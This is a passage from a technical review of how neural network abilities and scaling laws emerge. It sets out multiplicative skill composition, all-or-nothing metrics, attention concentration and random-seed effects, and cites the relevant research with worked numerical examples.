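When $\lambda_j\propto j^{-a}$ and $w_j\propto j^{-b}$ with $b>1$, the network has learned roughly the first $t^{1/a}$ directions by time $t$, and the remaining directions contribute a loss proportional to $t^{-(b-1)/a}$. Setting $a=b=\alpha+1$ gives the earlier case of a single weight per skill, where the loss has the same exponent as it does when skills are learned suddenly.

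The two explanations differ in the early part of each curve. A tenth of the way to the time when a direction reaches half strength, its loss has already fallen by 13% if it is learned gradually, but by only about 0.2% if its strength is a product of two weights that starts at 0.001. One can test this by isolating a part of the data that the model learns late and checking, on a linear time axis, whether its loss was already falling at the start.

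The flat early stretches in Wang, Yang and colleagues' token curves are evidence against the idea that models learn each skill gradually and independently. But they do not show that a product of weights causes the plateaus, because the models were trained with Adam, and competition between skills under such an optimizer can also cause a plateau.

### The statistics of language

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the data exponent from two measurable properties of text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, which the paper describes as $n^{-\beta}$. The second is how much a longer context helps prediction. The uncertainty left after $n$ previous tokens approaches its limit as $n^{-\gamma}$.

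In a dataset of $P$ tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is of order $P^{-1/2}$. A model can detect a correlation only if it is stronger than this noise, so the longest useful context grows as $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. If the model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach, the reducible loss falls as

$$L(P)-L_\infty\propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)} .$$

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measured values were $\gamma=0.325$ and $\beta=0.88$, which give an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles the exponent is 0.141. Ten times as much data should then remove about 35% of the reducible loss on TinyStories and 28% on Wikipedia. The loss curves of small transformers agreed with both predictions, although no parameters were fitted to those curves. The useful context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, so it is uncertain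 whether the theory holds for models with far more data and much longer contexts.

This theory also has thresholds, since a context of length $n$ becomes useful only once there are about $n^{2\beta}$ tokens of data. On TinyStories, doubling the useful context takes about 3.4 times as much data. However, the thresholds come from noise in the data rather than from interdependent parts of a network, and predictions improve gradually after each one.

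One could test this account against the skills account by tracking predictions that need only a few preceding words. If loss consists of missing skills, these predictions should keep improving for a long time as the model learns rarer facts. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, they should approach their limit quickly, and further gains should come mainly from more distant words. On TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues found this faster convergence for contexts of up to 12 tokens, but simple stories probably contain few rare facts, so an encyclopedia would be a better test.

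### Attention that has to concentrate

A third explanation needs no power law in the data at all. A softmax puts nearly all its weight on one item only if the scores are far apart, so a model that has to make sharp choices must keep increasing its scores. Let $\beta$ now stand for their typical size. An input remains undecided if its two highest scores, divided by $\beta$, differ by less than about $1/\beta$. If the data contain near-ties of every size, the share of undecided inputs is proportional to $1/\beta$, and so is the loss. Gradient flow then gives

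$$L\approx\frac{c}{\beta},\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\propto\frac{c}{\beta^2},\qquad \beta\propto t^{1/3},\qquad L\propto t^{-1/3}.$$

Ten times as much training removes 54% of the reducible loss. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derived this law for the softmax that produces a model's output. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) extended it to softmaxes anywhere in a network, including attention.

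The Pythia models have loss exponents close to one third. Late in training, the scores in some of their attention heads also grew roughly as $t^{1/3}$, while those in the output layer did not. A 160-million-parameter model was then trained to match another model's output scores directly, which bypasses the output softmax. Some attention scores still grew at about the same rate, and the tail of the loss curve again had an exponent of about one third. This is good evidence that the output softmax is not the only bottleneck, though it does not prove that attention causes the scaling law in ordinary training.

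Their exponent is much larger than the time exponent of 0.077 that the skills account would imply from the 0.083 Michaud and colleagues found for model size. The gap may arise because Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore first subtract an estimated floor from the loss, which makes a large difference to the fitted exponent. For example, a loss of $2+t^{-1/3}$ falls from 3 to 2.46 between $t=1$ and $t=10$. A pure power law fitted to those two points has an exponent of 0.085, whereas subtracting the floor of 2 first gives 1/3.

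Loss curves for single inputs should distinguish this theory from one in which skills appear suddenly. In the simplified attention model, an input with a fixed gap between its two highest scores has a loss proportional to $1/(e^{z}+1)^2$, where $z$ is the gap multiplied by $\beta$. Since $\beta$ grows only as $t^{1/3}$, where $t$ is training time, $t$ must increase by a factor of about 68,000 to cover the middle 90% of the improvement. This is far more gradual than the improvement for even a single weight, where the factor is 58. Narrow drops in these curves late in training would need another cause, such as the model first learning where to attend.

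Varying the skill frequencies in artificial data would also test these accounts. The skills account predicts a time exponent of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, which rises from 0.17 at $\alpha=0.2$ to 0.5 at $\alpha=1$. The attention account predicts one third for every $\alpha$. If both mechanisms operate, the slower one should dominate late in training, so the exponent would rise with $\alpha$ until $\alpha=0.5$ and then stay at one third.

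## Test scores that are products of component abilities

A test score can jump even when the abilities behind it improve gradually, if the test requires all of them at once. Each ability improves at its own pace, and the score is a product only because of that requirement. Researchers call this effect "multiplicative", but they use the same word for the feedback between components described earlier, where the learning signal is a product and learning itself therefore starts slowly and speeds up.

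Suppose a task has $n$ steps and a model gets step $i$ right with probability $p_i$, independently of the other steps. Its score on the whole task is then

$$\text{score}=p_1p_2\cdots p_n,\qquad \ln(\text{score})=\ln p_1+\ln p_2+\dots+\ln p_n .$$

For ten equally reliable steps:

| Success per step | Score on the whole task | $-\ln(\text{score})$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 80% | 11% | 2.2 |
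| 90% | 35% | 1.1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The first 30 points of improvement in per-step success add 11 points to the score, and the next 19 add almost 80. Taking the tenth root of the score gives the per-step success rate, which has no jump. The logarithm of the score is also smooth, because it turns the product into a sum to which each step contributes separately, as in an additive task.

The rule assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If two steps each succeed 80% of the time, the product is 64%, but the true score is 80% if the failures always coincide and 60% if they never do. The rule also fails when a model gets repeated attempts at the whole problem. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the example of a model that solves each of two subproblems half the time. With two separate attempts at each subproblem, it solves both with probability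 0.5625. With two attempts at the combined problem, the probability is only 0.4375, because a single attempt has to get both parts right.

### Small blue triangles

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, looked for the product rule in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each of their 5,000 training images showed one object with three attributes: shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). The training set covered four of the eight combinations, the large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one attribute. The researchers then asked the model to draw the other four. Three of these differ from some training combination in only one attribute, while the small blue triangle differs from every training combination in at least two.

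After each pass through the data (an epoch), the researchers generated 50 images per combination and used three classifiers to label shape, colour and size. The model got rough shapes and sizes right by epoch 4, but until about epoch 10 it drew nearly everything in red, the most common colour. It drew blue correctly at around epoch 20 for the unseen combinations nearer the training set, and only at around epoch 40 for the small blue triangle. With a fourth attribute, background colour, combinations again appeared in order of their distance from the training set.

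For the small blue triangle, the average of the three attribute scores rose fairly smoothly, while their product stayed low and then rose sharply. This supports the product rule less than it seems to, because Okawa and colleagues defined accuracy as a product, counting an image as correct only if all three attributes are right. A test of the rule would compare the share of fully correct images with the product of the three separate shares. If each attribute were right in 90% of images and errors were independent, 73% of images would be fully correct, but without independence the share could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

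The product also can't explain most of the suddenness here. The shape and size scores were already high, so the product mainly followed the colour score, which itself rose late.

Their toy model makes the limits of the rule clearer. If a model has a small chance $p$ of acquiring each ability at every step and never forgets one, it has all $n$ abilities after $t$ steps with probability

$$P=\big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n .$$

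With time in units of $1/p$, this gives:

| Abilities needed | Wait until 5% | Rise from 5% to 95% | Abruptness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 57 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 1.2 |

Requiring more abilities lengthens the wait before the score rises, in proportion to $\ln n$ for large $n$, but doesn't shorten the rise itself. Reducing the ratio of rise time to waiting time to 0.1 would take about $10^{18}$ abilities, whereas three components that start at 0.01 and are learned jointly give a ratio of 0.03. So when abilities improve gradually like this, a demanding test can delay the rise but can hardly make it sharp, at least on a linear time axis.

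Okawa and colleagues also trained a model on 15,000 photographs of faces labelled by gender, smile and hair colour. The model again tended to learn nearer combinations first, with one exception, which they attribute to the imbalance between men and women in the data. The classifiers were less reliable here, at 96%, 86% and 95%, so even perfect images would have scored only about 78% on the product if the classifiers' errors were independent.

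### Combinations of skills in text

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that as models grow, they should improve at combinations of skills almost as fast as at single skills. In their framework, understanding a piece of text takes $k$ skills, drawn at random from a very large set. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood each text, and $\theta$ is the fraction of texts on which it fails.

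The argument extends from single skills to pairs by joining the texts two by two. A joined text counts as a failure if either half fails, so the failure rate is at most $2\theta$. Each joined text needs $2k$ random skills, which can be regrouped as $k$ random pairs. The reasoning for single skills then applies to pairs, except that the failure rate has doubled. Halving the model's reducible loss cancels the doubling, and under the assumed scaling law, ten times more parameters and data roughly halve that loss. After a tenfold scale-up, the guarantee for pairs is therefore as good as the earlier guarantee for single skills, and after another tenfold scale-up the same holds for groups of four.

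The product rule leads to similar arithmetic. If a model succeeds at each skill 80% of the time, it succeeds at pairs of skills 64% of the time. Halving the failure rate per skill to 10% raises success on pairs to 81%. But Arora and Goyal don't assume that failures are independent, and their result is a lower bound, so a model may do better.

The theory does assume that texts mix skills at random, and that the loss on the questions closely tracks the reducible loss on ordinary next-word prediction. Much of the result depends on the second assumption, because every text already requires $k$ skills together, so a model that couldn't combine them would not have a low loss. The theory takes the fall in loss as given and doesn't explain how gradient descent achieves it. It doesn't predict a jump either. The paper uses the term "slow emergence" instead, and notes that quick transitions often appear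 on a logarithmic axis.

Liao, Chang and Hong (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, do get a threshold by adding a learning process to the same framework. This process resembles decoding an error-correcting code, where known symbols help recover missing ones. Skills emerge once the number of training texts per skill passes a critical value. The threshold comes from the learning process and does not depend on testing skills in combination.

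### How well the product rule predicts combined skills

For *Skill-Mix* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues asked chatbots to write a few sentences on a given topic that showed $k$ randomly chosen skills, such as metaphor, red herring or modus ponens. Full marks required every skill, the right topic, sensible text and at most $k-1$ sentences. They also reported the average fraction of skills shown, which allows a rough check of the product rule on two models of that time:

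| Skills $k$ | GPT-4: per skill | Product | Full marks | GPT-3.5: per skill | Product | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 75% | 56% | 53% |
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 68% | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| 4 | 88% | 60% | 52% | 54% | 9% | 8% |
| 5 | 86% | 47% | 36% | 51% | 3% | 4% |
| 6 | 84% | 35% | 29% | – | – | – |

The agreement is good for GPT-3.5 and worse for GPT-4 at higher $k$. Some of GPT-4's shortfall comes from the scoring, which takes the best of three attempts. If every skill succeeded independently 70% of the time per attempt, the best of three would show 86% of five skills on average but earn full marks only 42% of the time, below the $0.86^5 \approx 47\%$ that the product rule predicts.

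However, the fit uses per-skill scores from the same texts, and those scores drop as the number of combined skills, $k$, grows. GPT-3.5 showed 75% of the skills when combining two but 51% when combining five. Scores on skills tested alone would predict far too high a success rate for combinations, as a later experiment confirms.

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on texts that each showed one skill. Its success on single skills rose from 52% to 87%. The product rule would then predict a rise from 27% to 76% for pairs, but the actual figure went from 17% to 15%. When they added texts with two and three skills, pairs reached 51%, and groups of four, which the model had never seen in training, went from 0% to 8%. Combining therefore seems to be an ability of its own. It also carried over to kinds of skill that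 the model had seen only singly during fine-tuning: success with three of them rose from 4% to 37%. This goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers only combinations no larger than those in the training texts. (A second model, Mistral-7B, gained more from single-skill training, with pairs rising from 18% to 43%.)

It is less clear how far such an ability transfers. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), models could combine a skill with the learned skills it had been trained alongside, but not with skills held out of training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports only small gains from training on basic skills when the harder task also needs a new operation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found that putting examples of the simple tasks in the prompt could make models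 worse at the combined task.

### All-or-nothing metrics

Exact-match accuracy on a long answer is also roughly a product, of the model's accuracies on each token, because every token has to be right. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such metrics create most reported jumps in ability with model size. GPT-3 models' accuracy on sums with long answers rose sharply with size, but the number of token errors in the same answers fell smoothly. Larger test sets also showed that the small models' accuracy was low but not zero. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of claimed emergent abilities.

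Some transitions remain abrupt when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a four-option exam. Accuracy stayed near 25% until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and the probability of the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the predicted probabilities, improved before that point, but it can improve without any gain in knowledge. For example, a model that puts 25% on the right option and 75% on one wrong option scores 1.125, and spreading the 75% evenly over all three wrong options improves the score to 0.75. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks, including modular arithmetic, that stay irregular under other metrics.

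A smooth metric does not remove a hidden product of step success rates, though. Suppose an exam question takes ten internal steps and the model guesses among four options whenever one fails. The probability of the right answer is then 25% when each step succeeds 50% of the time, 33% at 80% and 51% at 90%. Every step improves gradually and the metric is continuous, but the score stays near chance before it climbs. Du and colleagues' result is evidence that the abrupt rise is not an artefact of thresholding, but it doesn't show which of the two multiplicative mechanisms is responsible.

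### Telling the mechanisms apart

To separate them, one has to measure or change the parts.

| Measurement | Parts improve gradually, test demands all | Parts learn only jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Score on each part | Rises from the start | Stays low, then rises quickly |
| Loss on the skill, added up over its steps | Falls from the start | Plateaus, then drops |
| One part supplied at test time | Score rises by a predictable factor | Little gain while other parts are missing |
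| One part supplied throughout training | Other parts learn as before | Other parts learn sooner and more smoothly |

The loss is useful because the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the correct tokens before it. This holds even when the tokens aren't independent. The loss helps only if the steps appear in the answer, which they don't in the exam example. The logarithm of a skill's strength is a poor substitute for the loss because, when two small weights amplify each other, their product grows exponentially and its logarithm rises linearly throughout the plateau.

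If a test score is the product of component abilities, supplying the correct results of some steps at test time should raise the score by a predictable amount. With ten independent steps at 80% accuracy each, supplying one correct result should raise the score from 11% to 13%, and supplying five should raise it to 33%. Supplying a part from the start of training is a stronger experiment, because the other parts' learning curves should change only if the parts are learned jointly. The clamping experiments on induction heads found such a change.

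Both mechanisms can act at once. Suppose each of ten skills has a strength equal to its chance of success, and each strength grows as a product of two weights, starting from 0.001. Each skill's curve is already S-shaped, with an abruptness ratio of 1.5, and a test that requires all ten has a sharper curve, with a ratio of 0.53. A test of ten gradual single-weight skills had a ratio of 2.9.

If the skills emerge at different times, the joint test doesn't show the earlier ones emerging. In the model of five skills with power-law frequencies, the fifth takes about 13 times as long to emerge as the first. The score on a test that needs all five stays near zero until the fifth emerges and then rises once, while the average score on the separate skills climbs in several steps. Someone who saw only the joint test would think the whole ability emerged when the fifth skill did.

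*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) also combines a threshold with a product. It links skills at random and assumes that a model can combine any skills connected by a chain of links. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the skills belongs to the largest connected group, the chance of being able to combine $m$ skills is at least $\gamma^m$. In a large random network, $\gamma$ stays near zero until the average skill has more than one link. Increasing the average from 1.5 links to three raises $\gamma$ from 58% to 94%, and raises the lower bound for ten skills from 0.5% to 54%. A benchmark that mixes tasks with different values of $m$ averages many such curves, so its score rises more smoothly than the score on any one kind of task.

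## From sudden learning in training to sudden gains with scale

A skill can appear suddenly in every training run and still show no jump as model size increases, if models of all sizes learn it at about the same point in training. Aoyama and colleagues found that model size has no significant effect on when induction heads form, so induction heads come close to this case.

A sudden gain in training becomes a sudden gain with size only if a model's size affects whether it learns the skill before training ends. A small model may have too few hidden units to represent the skill, as in the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, where each parity needs about four. Or it may be able to represent the skill but learn it too slowly.

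### One budget, two model sizes

Suppose a skill is a product of two balanced weights and starts at a millionth of its full strength, so that it follows the logistic curve from earlier. With a target of $S=1$, its strength in a small model passes 5% at time 5.4 and 95% at time 8.4. Suppose that a model twice as large learns twice as fast, so that it passes the same points at times 2.7 and 4.2. What a comparison of the two finds depends on when training stops:

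| Training budget | Strength in the small model | Strength in the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04% | 14% |
| 5 | 2% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 100% |

The small model can learn the skill, and with twice as much training it matches the larger model. The ability seems to emerge with scale when both models have a training budget of 5.

The same reasoning shows how sharp the jump with size will be. Let the speed of learning grow with model size as $N^{\mu}$ and the training budget as $N^{\nu}$. The final strength depends only on speed times budget, which grows as $N^{\mu+\nu}$. With an abruptness ratio $\rho$, the rise from 5% to 95% takes a factor of $1+\rho$ in time, so it takes a factor of

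$$(1+\rho)^{1/(\mu+\nu)}$$

in size. In the example $\rho=0.54$. If all sizes get the same budget ($\nu=0$), the rise covers a factor of 1.5 in size for $\mu=1$ and 2.4 for $\mu=0.5$. For $\mu=0.1$ the factor is 76, so a fairly sudden gain in training becomes a very gradual one with size.

If all models instead get the same compute, doubling the size halves the number of steps ($\nu=-1$). The larger model then does no better if it learns twice as fast, and worse if the speed-up is smaller. When compute grows and is split optimally between size and training time, training time grows as $N^{\alpha+1}$. At $\alpha=0.6$, the rise then happens within a factor of 1.3 in size even if size has no effect on learning speed, because larger models train for longer.

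*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) gives an example from the OLMo-2 language models. The model with 32 billion parameters learned to compare two entities after about 400 billion tokens, and the one with 13 billion after about 1 trillion. Both the size and the time differ by a factor of about 2.5, which would fit $\mu=1$, though two models are too few to measure an exponent. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned the task and kept relying on the position of the entities in the prompt. The paper attributes this to a lack of capacity, but the result could look the same if these models were learning too slowly to acquire the skill before training ended.

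### What extra width does for sparse parity

Researchers can widen a network trained on sparse parity without changing the task. If training were a blind search, $r$ times as many neurons would make $r$ times as many guesses at once, so training should finish about $r$ times sooner. Barak and colleagues tested this on parities of three relevant bits among 30, 40 or 50. They used widths from one neuron to 3 million, 1,000 runs per setting, and fresh examples at every step. Training times levelled off at large widths, where adding neurons mainly reduced the number of unusually slow runs.

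Suppose, for example, that each neuron needs 1,000 steps to build up its signal, plus a random delay that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 500 steps. The fastest of $r$ independent neurons then takes $1{,}000+500/r$ steps on average, which is 1,500 steps for one neuron, 1,050 for ten and 1,005 for a hundred. Greater width shortens the average random delay but doesn't reduce the initial 1,000 steps.

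Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, found a larger benefit from width when the network trains repeatedly on a small, fixed dataset. They extend the statistical query bound to four resources. For a network with $W$ weights, $T$ training steps and $D$ examples to learn every parity with probability above $\delta$, it needs roughly

$$W\times T\times D\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\delta\binom{n}{m}.$$

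This bound leaves open the possibility that a larger network can make up for a smaller dataset. To show that networks can really make this trade, Edelman and colleagues start each neuron with nonzero weights on only $s$ random inputs. A neuron is lucky if those inputs include all the relevant bits. With 100 bits, four of them relevant, and $s=10$, this happens to about one neuron in 19,000. But a lucky neuron needs on the order of $s^{m-1}$ examples to pick out the relevant bits instead of $n^{m-1}$, or 1,000 instead of 1 million. (Their guarantee for the full network requires more data than this.)

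They also ran about 200,000 experiments on networks of 10 to 100,000 neurons, using 100 to 1 million examples. Wide networks often learned from far fewer than $n^m$ examples. Extra width raised the success rate and reduced the number of steps, with both ordinary and sparse initial weights.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because a different resource was scarce in each. With fresh data at every step, an ordinary neuron eventually accumulates enough signal, so a lucky one only shortens training. On a small fixed dataset, the sampling noise in an ordinary neuron's gradient does not average out, however often the network trains on the same examples. The network may then need a lucky neuron to learn the parity at all. The same skill can therefore have a width threshold when data are scarce but not when they are plentiful.

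### Random arrival times in language models

In the Pythia experiments of Baherwani and colleagues, both chance and model size affected when language models acquired an ability. The researchers count an ability as emerged once the correct token becomes the model's most likely next token. Besides repeating a number sequence, the models had to complete a word they had seen earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, and choose the right one of two names in a sentence. As with the number sequence, larger models (up to 410 million parameters) learned these tasks earlier on average, but the timing varied widely with the random initial weights among models of the same size.

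To find out what the late models were missing, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had an ability with the one just before it. They ran the earlier model on the same prompt but replaced one head's attention pattern with the later model's, leaving the weights unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token, then transplanted the patterns of the top 16 together. This closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. For the number sequence, the transplanted patterns included those of a previous-token head and a copying head, the two parts of the induction circuit.

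The earlier model could therefore already use the right information when its heads attended to it. However, the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, which favours a positive result. Different prompts did share many of the same heads. For the number task in the largest model, two sets of 16 heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% by chance. Consecutive checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart, so the experiment shows what changed at the end of the wait but not why the wait was so long.

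Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a linear map, a task for which the correct attention pattern is known. The input has 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits is the parity of three input bits whose positions stay fixed throughout training. The model's loss fell in steps as it learned one output bit after another. At one such step, two heads together shifted from nearly even attention to focusing on the relevant bits. When the researchers added the correct pattern to the attention scores from the start, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

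The number of relevant bits had a large effect. With 8 input bits, the models learned every version. With 16, they did worst when about half the bits were relevant. With 32, they almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. The number of possible sets of relevant bits is also largest when half the bits are relevant. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits out of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32.

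More heads always lowered the final loss. Even with the total width fixed at 128, a model with 128 one-dimensional heads learned the linear map quickly. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has a separate chance of learning the pattern, so more heads make it more likely that at least one will. Their explanation resembles the lucky-neuron account of sparse parity, but they did not test it directly.

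Other ways of enlarging the model did not help. Models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn within 10,000 steps what a one-layer model learned reliably. On a second task, which required inferring a rule from context, extra layers did help, and very small heads slowed learning. Whether a larger model learns a skill sooner can therefore depend on which part is larger. The Pythia results cover only elementary abilities in models below 1 billion parameters. The synthetic patterns depend on fixed positions, unlike those of induction heads.

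### Two peaks across random seeds

If an ability appears suddenly but at a random time, then after a fixed number of training steps, some runs of the same model size will have it and others won't. Suppose the ability arrives at a random time between steps 50,000 and 150,000, and its rise takes 1,000 steps. At step 100,000, about half the runs have the ability, half lack it, and only 1% are in between. If a larger model shifts the range to between 30,000 and 110,000, about 88% of runs have it by step 100,000. The success rate across runs changes gradually with model size, even though very few runs are partway through acquiring the ability.

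Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) observed such groups directly in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. At each of several sizes, they trained 200 small transformers on addition problems up to length 35 and tested them on length 40. At many sizes, the accuracies formed one cluster of failures and one of successes. As the models got wider or deeper, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average accuracy and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually.

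A scaling curve with one run per size can make such a gradual change look like a threshold. If the success rates at four sizes are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, there is a 54% chance that the runs fail up to some size and succeed at every larger one. Averaging a few runs per size does not remove the problem. With three runs at each of the two middle sizes, there is still a 42% chance that at most one succeeds at the smaller size and at least two succeed at the larger.

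Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold, but at a smaller model size. Highly successful runs first appeared, quite suddenly, at three layers or at two heads per layer, which they interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so the size at which a typical run improves can greatly overstate the size the task requires.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any of its tokens, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them.

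Training large language models from scratch many times would cost too much, so for the MMLU exam the researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models and continued training. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, 80 runs of the model with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups: one scored near 0% because it did not give valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The runs with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25% or higher. The split mainly concerned the answer format, so it is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

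Longer training would not fix every failed run. In another experiment, transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two different rules. With six layers, most runs learned the correct rule and scored 100% on new sentences that distinguish the two, but some learned the other rule and scored 0%. Since both rules fit the training questions equally well, more training on those questions is unlikely to make a model switch. Larger models can even be less likely to succeed. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range as models got wider, although the successful runs kept improving.

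### Flat loss across compute budgets

Sometimes no trend appears before the jump, even with a smooth metric and a carefully chosen model size. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and graph search. For each compute budget, they tried many combinations of model size, batch size and learning rate, and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. On six tasks, this lowest loss stayed nearly flat or fell slowly over a range of budgets, then fell steeply. For addition, it was roughly constant before dropping to almost zero.

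Naidu and colleagues then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that read a quantity from a model's internal activations. They used the probes to look for features that represent useful intermediate results, such as the carry bits in addition. Some of these, which they call quiet features, were already readable at budgets where the loss was still flat. Others appeared only when the loss fell. They suggest that the quiet features bring little benefit because the model needs several of them together to produce a correct output.

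To check whether models use these features, the researchers erased them from the activations. In a model that had solved 16-bit addition, erasing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. Erasing a bit of the first number did not change the loss at 16 bits but raised it to 0.79 at 32 bits. These tests show that finished models rely on some of the features, but not that the features had to form before the loss could drop. Many quiet features also became harder to read again at the highest budgets, so the final solution may represent them differently.

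### What smaller runs can forecast

A small model's failure to learn a skill is weak evidence that a larger model will fail, and often weak evidence that the small model can't learn it. After one failed run, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate at that size is 95%. After ten failures in ten runs, it is still 26%. Running several seeds, and training some of them for much longer than planned, helps distinguish a model that can't learn the skill from one that was unlucky or slow.

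If small models sometimes learn the skill, researchers can use the times at which they learn it to forecast what share of larger models will have learned it by the end of a given training budget. The forecast assumes that the trend with size continues and that data, batch size and architecture change in a known way. If no small model learns the skill, there are no learning times to extrapolate from. If the loss is also flat, its curve can't show how close the jump is.

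Internal measurements might then help, but it is hard to use them to predict when an ability will appear. Probes like those of Naidu and colleagues require researchers to know in advance which intermediate results matter. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tried a more general measure, which estimates how many dimensions a model's representations effectively use. The measure ranked seven benchmarks in the same order in Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and in nearly the same order at 2.8 billion. But it gave no advance warning of gains on those benchmarks, which the paper attributes to the benchmarks being easy for the larger models. On a harder logical deduction task, the measure dipped and recovered within the first 1,000 training steps, and the ability emerged in the largest model about 49,000 steps later. The measure also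 dipped early on the seven easy benchmarks at all three model sizes, so the dip alone can't show when an ability will arrive.
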